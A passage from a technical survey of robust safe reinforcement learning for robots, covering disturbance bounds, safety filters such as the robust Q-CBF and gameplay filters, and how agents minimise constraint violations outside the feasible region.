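CoDRA was trained and tested on a simulated cart that balances two linked poles, one on top of the other. During training, the adversary could push the upper pole with a force of up to 5 in the simulator's units. In the tests, a constant force pushed it sideways instead. The table compares CoDRA's average cost with the lowest average cost among six other training methods.

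| Test force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 |

With CoDRA, the poles never fell at forces up to 2 and fell in 8% of runs at a force of 4. With the five other methods in the main comparison, they fell in 54% to 100% of runs at that force. At a force of 6, outside the training range, CoDRA's rate rose to 78%, and its advantage in cost was only marginally significant across 20 training runs per method.

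On an easier task with one pole, the training limit was 2.5. At a test force of 6, CoDRA's cost was 34.1, compared with 28.5 for training against an ordinary learned adversary and 28.8 for training without disturbances. CoDRA also did worse than both without any disturbance at test time. Lee and Lee suggest that it helps most when an unrestrained adversary would cause falls that the controller can't recover from.

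The ratio resembles input-to-state safety, which limits the depth of a violation in proportion to the disturbance, but CoDRA provides no such limit. The ratio describes one controller against one learned adversary, and a constant test force is not the worst possible disturbance.

### Estimating the disturbance from data

An agent with a model of its own motion can measure the disturbance after each step by subtracting the predicted next state from the observed one. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, used such measurements to set the disturbance bound for a small drone during flight. The drone flew through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air from its rotors bounced off the walls and disturbed it more and more.

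A simple regression model used the recent states, actions and disturbances to predict the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the disturbance over the next few steps. The assumed range was then

$$[\hat\mu - 3\hat\sigma,\; \hat\mu + 3\hat\sigma]$$

Before each action, the program calculated every position the drone could reach under disturbances in this range. It allowed the action only if none of these positions touched an obstacle and the drone could return to its current state from each one. Otherwise a conventional controller took over.

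In the canyon, the program accepted 63.1% of the learning controller's actions on average, compared with 25.0% when it used a fixed worst-case bound. Each figure comes from five flights. Accepting more actions gives the learning controller more practice, but it does not show that the flights were equally safe. Replacing an action with the conventional controller's did not guarantee safety either, because that controller was designed for a drone without disturbances.

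The three-standard-deviation rule also leaves out 0.27% of disturbances if they follow a normal distribution and the estimates are perfect. At 50 steps a second, that is about one every 7 seconds in each direction of motion. Many of these do no harm, but a proof that assumes disturbances always stay within the range no longer applies. Hadjiloizou and colleagues note that their method does not on its own handle a person suddenly pushing the drone, because the push can't be predicted from recent data.

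A robot that works from camera images may not have a physical model that separates disturbances from ordinary motion. It can instead use a *world model*, a neural network that compresses images into a list of numbers and predicts how these numbers change after each action. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* introduces LUCID, a method for finding plausible disturbances in such a model.

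LUCID's adversary changes the world model's prediction, but the changed prediction must stay close to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A separate detector penalizes predicted states that look unlike anything in the training data. Without the detector, the adversary can produce impossible events, such as a block falling off a surface in a way that no real block could.

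The program uses recordings that the model has not trained on to limit how far a prediction may change. For each recording, it finds the largest gap between the model's prediction and what happened. It then sets the limit so that, for example, 99% of recordings stay within it. This is an application of *conformal prediction*. If a new run comes from the same conditions as the recordings, all its transitions stay within the limit with at least the chosen probability. The highest probability the method can guarantee depends on the number of recordings. With 50 recordings, it is 50/51, or about 98%.

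An experiment with a simulated car, whose position was randomly disturbed, shows how much the disturbance limit matters. The researchers knew the true disturbances, so they could use a grid to calculate which states were robustly safe.

| Limit on changes to the prediction | Safe states classified as unsafe | Unsafe states classified as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated limit | 0.1% | 27.1% |
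| Calibrated limit | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Twice the calibrated limit | 73.3% | 0.7% |

Halving the limit quadrupled the share of unsafe states that the method missed, and doubling it made the method reject most safe states. In driving tests, the car failed in 2.1% of runs with the calibrated limit and in 21.8% when the safety check used the world model's average predictions.

LUCID also reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% on a real robot arm that slid a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. To vary the friction, the spatula was either left bare or covered with one of two kinds of tape. In a simulated task where an arm had to slide one block onto another, LUCID raised the success rate of one controller from 44% to 73%. A version without the detector for unfamiliar states never completed the task. It failed in 43% of runs and ran out of time in the rest.

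LUCID can find only outcomes that its world model has learned to represent. If a new spatula is much more slippery than any in the recordings, the true motion of the egg may lie outside the calibrated set. The probability guarantee also weakens when the adversary leads the model into sequences of states that are rare in the recordings.

### Robustness without an adversary

Massiani and colleagues found that a common training technique can make a policy more robust without any adversary or disturbance bound. *Entropy regularisation* rewards a policy for choosing its actions randomly. The agent maximizes

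$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big( r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \Big)\right], \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \ln \pi(a)$$

The entropy $H$ is zero if the policy always chooses the same action. With $n$ available actions, it reaches its maximum of $\ln n$ when all are equally likely. The *temperature* $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy relative to the ordinary reward.

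Now suppose that failure carries a very large penalty. A good policy must then avoid every action that leads out of the viability kernel, so it can spread its choices only over the viable actions:

$$H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \ln\big(\text{number of viable actions in } s\big)$$

A state with four viable actions allows a bonus of up to $1.39\alpha$ per step, while a state with only one allows none. The agent also collects bonuses in later states, so it tends to prefer states from which it will continue to have many viable actions.

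Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world with a fenced cliff. A strip three squares wide, with a cliff on one side and a fence on the other, is enough to show the effect. At each step the agent moves one square towards the cliff or the fence, and if it walks into the fence, it stays where it is. If there is no other reward or discounting and the penalty for falling is prohibitively large, the best policy makes every safe sequence of moves equally likely.

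From the middle square, there are six safe sequences of three moves. Two begin with a step towards the cliff and four with a step towards the fence, so the agent steps towards the fence twice as often, although both steps are viable. It favours the fence because only one safe move is available at the cliff edge, and it does so without being told that the edge is risky.

This preference helps when noise changes the agent's actions. If every action in a state is viable, the agent survives whichever one the noise produces. Massiani and colleagues found in experiments that entropy regularisation made policies more robust to such noise, but they did not prove a bound on how much noise a policy can withstand. Other disturbances can have effects that no action could. For example, a gust that moves the agent two squares at once would blow it off the cliff from the middle square, and counting viable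 actions does not capture this risk.

The penalty must also be large enough for the temperature. Under the optimal random policy at temperature $\alpha$, an action whose long-term value is lower by $\Delta$ is less likely by a factor of $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$. Suppose an agent at the edge can either take one safe action or jump, and jumping is worse by 10 points. It jumps about once in 22,000 decisions at a temperature of 1, but 12% of the time at a temperature of 5. A designer who raises the temperature must therefore also raise the penalty or have the finished agent always take its most probable action.

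### Choosing a method and a bound

The designer can use measurements to estimate how low the disturbance bound can be, while the strength of the agent's control limits how high it can be. For the double integrator, for example, the bound must stay below 1. If flight records show disturbances of up to 0.3, the designer could plan for 0.5 to allow for larger ones that haven't been recorded. This would reduce the area of the robust safe set by about 12%, while planning for 0.9 would reduce it by about 61%.

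The methods differ in the information they need and in how they respond to a disturbance that is larger than planned.

| Method | What the designer must provide | If the real disturbance is larger |
|---|---|---|
| FARR | A range of conditions and a minimum return | The controller may never have practised on it |
| Feasibility-Guided Exploration | A range of conditions and a simulator with repeatable results | The policy may fail, even if the condition is solvable |
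| Staged bounds | A simplified physical model and a highest bound | Training provides no examples beyond the highest bound |
| CoDRA | A cost that is never negative and a cap on force in training | Performance may worsen sharply, as with the two poles |
| Online estimation | A model of the undisturbed motion and recent measurements | The range can adapt to gradual changes but not to a sudden push |
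| LUCID | Varied recordings and examples of failure | The calibrated set may not contain the real outcome |
| Entropy regularisation | A failure penalty and a temperature | The agent may have more safe actions left, but has no guarantee |

A designer who doesn't know how strong the disturbances will be can use entropy regularisation instead of choosing a physical bound. The temperature then determines how far the agent stays from danger, but it is hard to convert into newtons or wind speeds. A bound in physical units is easier to check against measurements. For example, the drone's program can compare the actual disturbance with the predicted range after every step.

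## Safety filters that check each action against disturbances

A safety filter handles safety separately from the task. A task policy proposes an action, and the filter passes it or changes it before it reaches the motors, so one filter can work with many task policies. The filter needs a safety value to evaluate each action, and for complex robots this value usually comes from adversarial training.

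### Switching at the last moment

The simplest filter looks one step ahead. It passes the task action if every disturbance in the assumed set leads to a state in the robust safe set, and otherwise hands control to the fallback policy:

$$u(x) = \begin{cases} u^{\text{task}} & \text{if } \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V\big(f(x,u^{\text{task}},d)\big) \ge 0 \\ \pi^{\text{fallback}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

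The fallback policy chooses the action with the best worst-case safety value. If $V$ is exact, this filter overrides only actions that could take the agent out of the robust safe set.

Suppose the car on ice from the earlier example is heading for an obstacle at 20 metres per second. Its controller acts ten times a second, and its task policy never brakes. At distance $D$ from the obstacle and speed $v$, the safety value is $D - v^2/16$, the distance that would be left after full braking on the worst ice. At 27 metres, the filter allows one more step without braking, because that step brings the car to 25 metres, where the safety value is zero. At 25 metres, the filter applies full braking.

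A safety filter that intervenes only as a last resort can startle a human driver. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared such a filter with a smoother one in a car racing simulator. In a study with 83 participants, drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with the smoother filter, which was at least as robust.

### Limiting how fast the safety value may fall

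The smoother filter uses a *control barrier function* $h$, which is negative in every failure state. The stochastic barrier functions described earlier limit how fast the margin shrinks on average. A robust one limits how fast it shrinks under the worst disturbance. At every state with $h(x) \ge 0$, some action must satisfy

$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} h\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ge \beta\big(h(x)\big)$$

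Here $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0) = 0$. With $\beta(r) = 0.9r$, for example, $h$ can fall by at most 10% per step. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the task action.

The table applies this 10% rule to the car, using the car's safety value as $h$. Each row assumes the car is still travelling at 20 metres per second at that distance.

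| Distance | Safety value | Braking by the switching filter | Braking by the barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | None | None |
| 40 m | 15 m | None | 4 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 m | None | 6 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5 m | None | 8 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 10 m/s² | 10 m/s² |

The barrier filter starts braking earlier and more gently. The price is that it sometimes changes actions that are still safe.

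Engineers have traditionally designed barrier functions by hand from equations of motion. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) explains that if the control enters these equations linearly, the barrier condition in continuous time is also linear in the control. Finding the closest permitted action is then a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. A walking robot's feet keep hitting and leaving the ground, so its equations rarely take such a simple form, and its designer may have only a simulator.

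### The robust Q-CBF

Oh and colleagues remove the need for equations by using the kind of critic that adversarial training produces. They define

$$Q(x,u,d) = \min\big\{g(x),\; V(f(x,u,d))\big\}$$

which is the smaller of the present safety margin and the next state's safety value. Their filter, the robust Q-CBF, chooses the action closest to the task action that satisfies

$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} Q(x,u,d) \ge \beta\big(V(x)\big)$$

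where $\beta(r) \le r$ for all $r \ge 0$. Once a network has learned $Q$, the filter can evaluate any candidate action without calculating the next state. *Safety with Agency* had introduced a version without disturbances.

A filter of this kind is useful only if it never runs out of permitted actions. Oh and colleagues prove this for exact values and any starting state in the robust safe set:

1. **A permitted action exists now.** By definition, the fallback action guarantees a $Q$ of at least $V(x)$ against every disturbance in $\mathcal{D}$. Since $V(x) \ge 0$, it follows that $V(x) \ge \beta(V(x))$, so the fallback action satisfies the constraint.
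2. **Every permitted action leads to a state where step 1 applies again.** The constraint gives $Q(x,u,d) \ge \beta(V(x))$ for every $d$ in $\mathcal{D}$. The next state's safety value is at least $Q(x,u,d)$, and $\beta(V(x))$ is at least zero. The next state is therefore in the robust safe set.

Step 2 fails if the disturbance is outside the assumed set $\mathcal{D}$, because the constraint bounds the next state's value from below only for disturbances in $\mathcal{D}$. The agent may still land inside the region, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

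If the agent is already outside the region, step 1 fails. For example, when the car is 22 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second, its safety value is −3 metres. Extending the 10% rule to negative values would require an action that guarantees a value of at least −2.7. But $V(x)$ is by definition the highest value any action can guarantee, so no action passes. Relaxing the rule to $\beta(r) = r$ would allow the fallback action, but the relaxed rule would guarantee only that the value stays at or above −3.

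Hand-designed barrier functions can leave the agent with no permitted action even inside their own region. *BRACE* (2026) shows that, when control is limited, there is a disturbance size above which some disturbance, at some state in the region, leaves no control that satisfies the barrier condition.

### When no action passes

Oh and colleagues define their filter only for states inside the robust safe set, so a real robot needs another rule for states outside it. The simplest rule is to use the fallback policy, which still maximizes the worst-case value. The car at 22 metres would brake fully and would stop in time if the ice turned out to be mild.

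Many filters instead add *slack*, a number that measures how far the chosen action falls short of the constraint. A large penalty on slack keeps it at zero whenever some action satisfies the constraint. Otherwise the filter chooses an action that needs little slack. This keeps the software from failing when no action satisfies the constraint, but it doesn't restore the safety guarantee. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the safety certificate is not enforced at any step with positive slack, so it reports how often slack occurs separately from how often the agent violates its limits.

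Slack also does not ensure that the agent returns to the feasible region. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, point this out for filters that plan several steps ahead, and add constraints that steer the system back towards the region where the original filter works. *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) likewise adds a separate recovery constraint. When the system is outside the region, *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) drives it back if a permitted control exists, and uses slack if none does.

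If the barrier function covers only part of the robust safe set, it is easier to guarantee that an agent pushed out of the covered region can return, because an agent just outside it may still be robustly safe. Covering the whole set gives the task policy more freedom, but an agent pushed out is then no longer robustly safe.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists responses for a robot with no permitted action. The robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that its designers checked in advance. If this fails, it reverses to the last state that had a permitted action, then searches for a new plan, and finally calls a human operator. These responses suit a wheeled robot better than a toppling one, which cannot stop or reverse its fall.

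### Tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadruped

Oh and colleagues first tested the robust Q-CBF on an upright pendulum that fails if it leans more than 60 degrees. Its angle $\theta$ from upright obeys

$$\ddot\theta = 10\sin\theta + \frac{u}{2} + \frac{F}{2}\cos\theta$$

where the control $u$ lies between −20 and 20 and the disturbance $F$ between −2 and 2. With only two state variables, a grid can provide the exact robust safe set for comparison. The learned region nearly matched it, while two regions from hand-designed functions were much smaller.

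According to the formulas, full control can stop the pendulum in time against the worst disturbance if it passes through the upright position at up to about 3.0 radians per second. The better of the two hand-designed functions allows only about 1.0, and the other allows 0.5.

The researchers then started 20 runs near the edge of each filter's region and applied the disturbances that were worst for that filter. All three filters kept every run safe, but the Q-CBF let the pendulum move more freely.

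In the second test, the simulated Go2 had to walk forward under pushes of up to 50 newtons. Searching for the worst push for every candidate action would take too long on a robot with 36 state variables, so the Q-CBF uses a learned adversary that receives both the state and the candidate action. Oh and colleagues trained this adversary against controllers from many stages of several training runs to prepare it for the unusual actions that a filter might consider.

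| Filter | Safe runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 (16%) |
| Switching filter | 19 (38%) |
| Robust Q-CBF | 50 (100%) |

The switching filter also made the robot jerk back and forth between the task policy and the fallback policy, so the robot often made little progress. The Q-CBF filter made smaller changes to the robot's actions, and the robot walked steadily.

Even with 50 safe runs out of 50, the failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. A more serious limitation is that the test used the same adversary that the Q-CBF used to predict pushes, so it doesn't show how well the filter works against an adversary that has learned to exploit it. The proof doesn't show this either, because it assumes exact values. For the learned version, Oh and colleagues prove only that an action that passes against the learned adversary also passes against slightly altered versions of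 it, provided none of those versions is more harmful.

### Why switching late is risky with a learned value

The switching filter uses only the sign of the safety value, which a small error near zero can change. If the task policy keeps pushing towards danger, the filter lets the agent come up to the boundary, where such errors matter most. The fallback policy must then be almost perfect, because a state with a value of zero has no margin for a poor action.

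Suppose the car is 26 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. Its true safety value is 1 metre, and one more step without braking would lower it to −1 metre. If the network overestimates that value by 1 metre, it outputs zero and the switching filter allows the step. On the worst ice, the car then hits the obstacle at 4 metres per second.

With the barrier filter, a car that started braking at 45 metres has slowed to about 17 metres per second when it is 26 metres away, and its safety value is about 7 metres. One wrongly permitted step without braking would reduce that value by less than 2 metres, so the filter has time to correct the mistake.

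Both filters fail if the network's error persists. If the network overestimated every value by 3 metres, the barrier filter would also let the car hit the obstacle on the worst ice.

A designer can also make a switching filter act earlier by setting its threshold above zero. This gives it some of the same safety margin as the barrier constraint. Oh and colleagues describe a switching rule with a threshold of zero, so the gap between 38% and 100% may overstate the benefit of the barrier constraint itself.

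### Simulating a match before acting

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the learned value with a short simulation at run time. The simulated robot takes the proposed task action once and then follows the fallback policy, while a learned adversary attacks it throughout. If the robot reaches a stable, lowered stance within three simulated seconds without falling first, the filter keeps the task policy. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback policy. On the real robots, the filter ran about 3.5 of these simulations per second, so each result applied to several actions.

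The robot has to reach the stable stance because it could still be upright when a short simulation ends but already be certain to fall. When Nguyen and colleagues shortened the matches to ten steps in a simulated test, the filter still prevented every failure, but it intervened more often. A version that required only survival failed more often than the task policy did without any filter.

The simulation removes some of the uncertainty in a learned value, because it runs the filter's actual fallback policy and calculates the resulting motion. If the simulated robot falls and the simulator is accurate, some sequence of allowed pushes would make the robot fall when it takes the task action and then follows this fallback policy. If the simulated robot stays upright, the action may still be unsafe, because a better adversary might have caused a fall.

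The researchers trained the filter on flat ground with forces of up to 50 newtons. They then pulled a Ghost Robotics S40, another four-legged robot, with a rope and had it cross a sloping area with foam mounds, terrain not used in training. The comparison filter switched to the fallback policy when the learned value dropped below a tuned threshold.

| Test on the S40 | Gameplay filter | Learned-value filter | No filter |
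|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with pulling, without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All pulls withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Pulls of up to about 55 newtons withstood | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Runs on rough ground, without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With the gameplay filter, the weakest pull that made the robot fall reached a peak force of 52.7 newtons, just above the bound used in training. The learned-value filter failed at 40 newtons, well below that bound. On rough ground, the gameplay filter made the robot safer but slower. Successful crossings took 41 seconds on average with the filter and 16 seconds without one. Nguyen and colleagues caution that nobody can repeat pulls by hand exactly, so their table gives only a rough comparison.

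On a real Go2 robot, the gameplay filter prevented a fall in eight of ten runs, including all five in which the pulls stayed within 50 newtons. Both failures came at forces above 100 newtons, though the filter also withstood one pull of 215 newtons. Without the filter, the robot fell in all ten runs under the same task policy. The manufacturer's own walking controller had seven safe runs, so the filter mainly made a fragile walking policy about as robust as a commercial one.

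In a much harder test in simulation, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary specifically to defeat the finished filter and played 1,000 matches. The robot avoided failure in only 3% of them, compared with 84% under random forces. Some failures may have been unavoidable from the starting state, but the fallback policy alone survived 17% of matches against the same adversary, so switching between the two policies created weaknesses that the fallback policy did not have on its own. The researchers conclude that such a filter should not be in sole charge of a system where failure would be catastrophic.

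Filters of this family can also protect a robot from an opposing player, as in the robot game of *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026).

### Adjusting the assumed disturbance to the floor

The filters above keep the same disturbance bound throughout a run. That bound may become too low when a robot walks from dry concrete onto oil, even if nobody pushes it. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) built a filter that updates the bound as the robot walks. The filter is meant to prevent collisions and leaves balance to the walking controller.

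The filter models the robot as a simple vehicle with a position and a heading. It compares where the robot should have gone over two seconds with where it went, and treats the difference as a disturbance. A network predicts the safety value from the estimated disturbance bound and a laser scan of the surroundings. The researchers trained the network on solutions computed on a grid for 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles, with many disturbance bounds. If the filter has to intervene and no command satisfies its constraint, it relaxes the constraint with a slack variable.

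The filter was tested with five controllers on a Unitree Go1, an earlier relative of the Go2, in a maze of walls and round obstacles. In half the runs, an oil-soaked tarpaulin lay in front of the first obstacle.

| Floor | Successful runs with the filter | Successful runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Slippery | 40 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

One of the controllers came with its own safety system, Agile But Safe, which does not estimate disturbances. On the normal floor, Agile But Safe succeeded in nine of ten runs and the adaptive filter succeeded in all ten. On oil, the adaptive filter succeeded in eight runs, but Agile But Safe succeeded in only two because it intervened too late.

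Nine of the 50 filtered runs on the slippery floor still ended in a collision. Lin and colleagues explain that the real disturbance can exceed the estimate, and that the estimate takes time to rise after the floor changes. During this delay, the failure in step 2 of the Q-CBF proof can occur. In a cluttered space, an estimate that is too high can make the filter so cautious that the robot stops making progress.

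### Filters that also protect the task

A filter that only prevents failure can make a task impossible. For example, it may stop a robot from jumping over a gap because staying put is safest. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) presents a filter that also preserves the robot's ability to reach a target and remain there safely, a requirement the paper calls *strict reach-avoid-stay*. "Strict" means that the robot may not leave the target after first entering it.

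The method learns two values in turn. The first, the *stay value* $V_S$, is an ordinary safety value with leaving the target treated as a failure. It is at least zero in the part of the target where the robot can remain safely forever under every disturbance in $\mathcal{D}$. For the jump, this part includes stable landings on the far side but excludes landings that end in a fall.

The *reach value* $V_R$ then describes whether the robot can get to this part of the target without failing on the way. It also counts an unstable landing as a failure. For each value there is a matching $Q$, and the filter changes its constraint on arrival:

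$$\min_{d} Q_R(x,u,d) \ge \beta_R\big(V_R(x)\big) \;\text{ before arrival}, \qquad \min_{d} Q_S(x,u,d) \ge \beta_S\big(V_S(x)\big) \;\text{ afterwards}$$

For exact values, the proof follows the same two steps as for the robust Q-CBF. From almost every state where success is possible, the filter keeps it possible, provided the set of boundary states where $V_R$ is zero has zero volume. Once the robot enters the safe part of the target, it stays there.

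The theorem does not guarantee that the robot will reach its destination. If the task policy keeps the robot standing at the edge of the gap, the robot could satisfy the constraint indefinitely, because the jump remains possible. Progress has to come from the task policy or from the filter's changes to its actions.

This was tested on a simulated Go2 that had to cross a 25-centimetre gap while a learned adversary pushed it with up to 30 newtons. The task policy could only walk towards the far side. Each of three filters was tested for 1,000 episodes.

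| Filter | No failure | Reached the far side | Crossed, landed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids failure only | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Also requires reaching the target | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Also requires staying there safely | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The filter that only avoided failure almost never completed the jump. The one that also required reaching the target usually got the robot across, but often left it unable to land safely. The full filter turned the walking policy's commands into a crouch, a jump and a stable landing, though it still failed in about 13% of episodes. The pushes came from an adversary trained the same way as the filter's own, so one trained differently might cause more failures. A real Go2 also crossed the gap with the full filter, but the paper gives no success rate for the real robot.

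The filter had a similar effect in simulated car races without disturbances, where the target was a position ahead of the opponent. It avoided collisions in 98.0% of 1,000 races, about the same as the filter that only prevented failure. But it averaged 9.6 successful overtakes per race instead of 1.0, because the other filter usually left the car stuck behind a slower opponent.

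## What an agent should optimise once it is outside the feasible region

When a disturbance pushes an agent out of the feasible region, the simplest safety filter switches to the fallback policy, which minimises the worst future violation. This is a reasonable aim just before a collision, but it can leave an agent outside its limits forever, because returning may require a brief, larger violation. An agent that minimises the sum of its future violations may accept the larger one to end the rest.

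### Why a hard constraint gives no guidance

No policy can satisfy a strict safety rule from an unviable state, so the rule does not favour a mild failure over a severe one. Training methods often enforce such a rule with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on violations that rises while the agent breaks the rule and falls while it complies. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, give each starting state $s$ its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$, which a neural network predicts. The policy then minimises the average over starting states of

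$$-V^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\,\big(C^\pi(s) - \kappa\big)$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected reward, $C^\pi$ the expected discounted cost and $\kappa$ the budget. Training changes $\lambda(s)$ in proportion to the overspend $C^\pi(s) - \kappa$, but never lets it fall below zero. The result depends on the state:

- If the best policy stays below the budget, the multiplier falls to zero.
- If the best policy spends exactly the budget, the multiplier settles at a finite value.
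- If every policy overspends, the multiplier rises without limit.

Suppose every policy from some state exceeds the constraint limit by at least 0.5, and each update adds 0.01 times the excess to that state's Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier then grows by at least 0.005 per update, reaching at least 5 after 1,000 updates and 500 after 100,000. Ma and colleagues therefore treat a state as infeasible once its multiplier passes a threshold.

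A very large multiplier makes the reward negligible beside the violations, so the agent aims to reduce the violations. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect for building controllers that plan ahead. If the penalty grows linearly with the violation and its weight is large enough, the controller finds the hard-constraint solution wherever one exists. Where none exists, it approaches the solution with the least violation as the weight grows.

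However, "least violation" can mean several things, and the definition chosen determines what the agent does outside the feasible region. The choice hardly matters inside the region, because a safe policy has no violations to measure there.

As the multipliers for infeasible states grow very large, the network that outputs them may also raise them for feasible states nearby, where the agent then becomes too cautious to earn much reward. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, cap the multiplier to keep training from diverging. They prove that the solution to the capped problem approaches that of the original problem as the cap rises.

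### When there is a way back

Without disturbances, an agent outside the viability kernel can return only after visiting the failure set, as Massiani and colleagues also point out. If it could return without failing, it could then stay safe forever, so it would already have been inside the kernel.

Returning to the feasible region is a sensible goal only if the failure can be reversed. A drone that has flown above its height limit can come down again. A car that hits a wall at 60 kilometres per hour cannot undo the crash, so once a collision is unavoidable, the agent can only control how hard the car hits.

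An agent outside the robust safe set but still inside the kernel, like the car 22 metres from the obstacle, can return to the set without failing if disturbances are mild.

An agent may also have left the region its own policy can handle without leaving the feasible region. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) calls a state recoverable if a modified policy can safely return the car to the region the original policy can handle.

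### Worst violation or summed violation

Yu and colleagues' method, RCRL, uses the worst future violation, and RESPO uses the discounted sum. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RESPO partly because RCRL does not ensure a return. For a policy $\pi$ in a system without randomness, the two quantities are

$$W^\pi(s) = \max_{t \ge 0}\,\big[-g(s_t)\big], \qquad C^\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t)$$

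Here $g$ is the safety margin, and $c$ is the size of the violation, which is zero while the agent is within its limits.

RCRL solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[V^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}_{s \in \mathcal{K}} - W^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}_{s \notin \mathcal{K}}\Big] \quad \text{subject to } W^\pi(s) \le 0 \text{ for starting states } s \in \mathcal{K}$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the viability kernel and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. From inside the kernel, the agent earns as much reward as it can without ever failing. From outside, it ignores the reward and minimises $W$, which is the safety value with its sign reversed. An RCRL agent outside the kernel therefore has the same aim as a fallback policy trained without disturbances. RESPO's version for systems without randomness has the same form, with $C$ in place of $W$.

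Suppose a gust has blown a rover into an area that is 4 degrees too hot. The only way out leads through a spot that is 5 degrees too hot, and crossing it takes one step. An RCRL agent minimises the worst violation, which is 4 if it stays and 5 if it leaves, so it stays forever. A RESPO agent minimises the discounted sum of violations, which is $4/(1-\gamma)$ for staying and 5 for leaving, so it leaves for any discount factor above 0.2.

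Minimising the sum of violations has a drawback too, because it can favour one large violation over many small ones. At $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, one violation of 30 gives a lower discounted sum than a hundred violations of 1.

| Option | Worst violation | Discounted sum at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of 5, then safe | 5 | 5 |
| Violations of 4 forever | 4 | 400 |
| One violation of 30, then safe | 30 | 30 |
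| A hundred violations of 1, then safe | 1 | 63 |

If the violations are degrees of overheating, 30 degrees might melt a part that tolerates 1 degree for hours. The designer can correct for this by changing the cost, for example to the square of the violation. The single violation of 30 then has a cost of 900, compared with 63 for the hundred small ones. The rover still leaves its hot area at this discount factor, because 25 is far less than 1,600.

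Minimising the worst violation can also fail to return an agent to the feasible region, even when returning is easy. For example, a double integrator must stay within 5 of the centre and can accelerate by at most 0.5. At position 4 with an outward speed of 2, it needs a distance of 4 to stop, so even full braking takes it to position 8. Minimising the worst violation favours braking, but once the agent is at rest, its worst violation from then on is 3 whether it stays or returns. Minimising the sum of violations favours returning, because every further step outside adds to the sum.

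Ganai and colleagues trained both methods on this system and started the agents inside the limits but outside the kernel. The RESPO agent returned to the kernel and the RCRL agent did not. The test made RCRL's task harder than necessary because it assigned a cost of 1 to every violation, whatever its size. The worst violation was therefore 1 from every starting state outside the kernel, and the agent gained nothing by braking. A cost that increased with the size of the violation would have rewarded braking, but the tie after stopping would remain.

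The worst violation is also a weaker training signal. If an agent's violations fall from 4, 4 and 5 to 1, 1 and 5, its worst violation from the start is still 5, so the signal does not reflect the improvement.

Yu and colleagues mainly tested whether RCRL keeps an agent inside the feasible region, and it does this well. On a double integrator, the region it learned closely matched the exact one. In another simulation, a drone had to fly a circle that lay partly outside its permitted heights. RCRL's final policy followed the circle closely where it could and never broke the height limits. A drone trained with a hand-designed barrier function also kept to the limits, but only by flying back and forth horizontally. RCRL broke the limits early in training because it explores the edge of the region.

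### How RESPO estimates the chance of failure

RCRL assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. With random gusts, most states carry some risk, so a state is no longer simply feasible or infeasible. RESPO replaces the yes-or-no question with the probability $\phi^\pi(s)$ that policy $\pi$ will ever enter the failure set from state $s$. It satisfies

$$\phi^\pi(s) = \max\big\{\mathbb{1}_{s \text{ is a failure}},\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^\pi(s')\big]\big\}$$

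where $s'$ is the next state. The probability is 1 in a failure state and otherwise equals the average over possible next states.

The full objective uses $\phi^*$, the failure probability of the safest policy, to weight the two aims:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[V^\pi(s)\,\big(1-\phi^*(s)\big) - C^\pi(s)\,\phi^*(s)\Big]$$

with the constraint that $C^\pi(s) = 0$ with probability $1-\phi^*(s)$. If failure is avoidable for certain, the agent pursues reward under the strict condition. If failure is certain, it only minimises violations.

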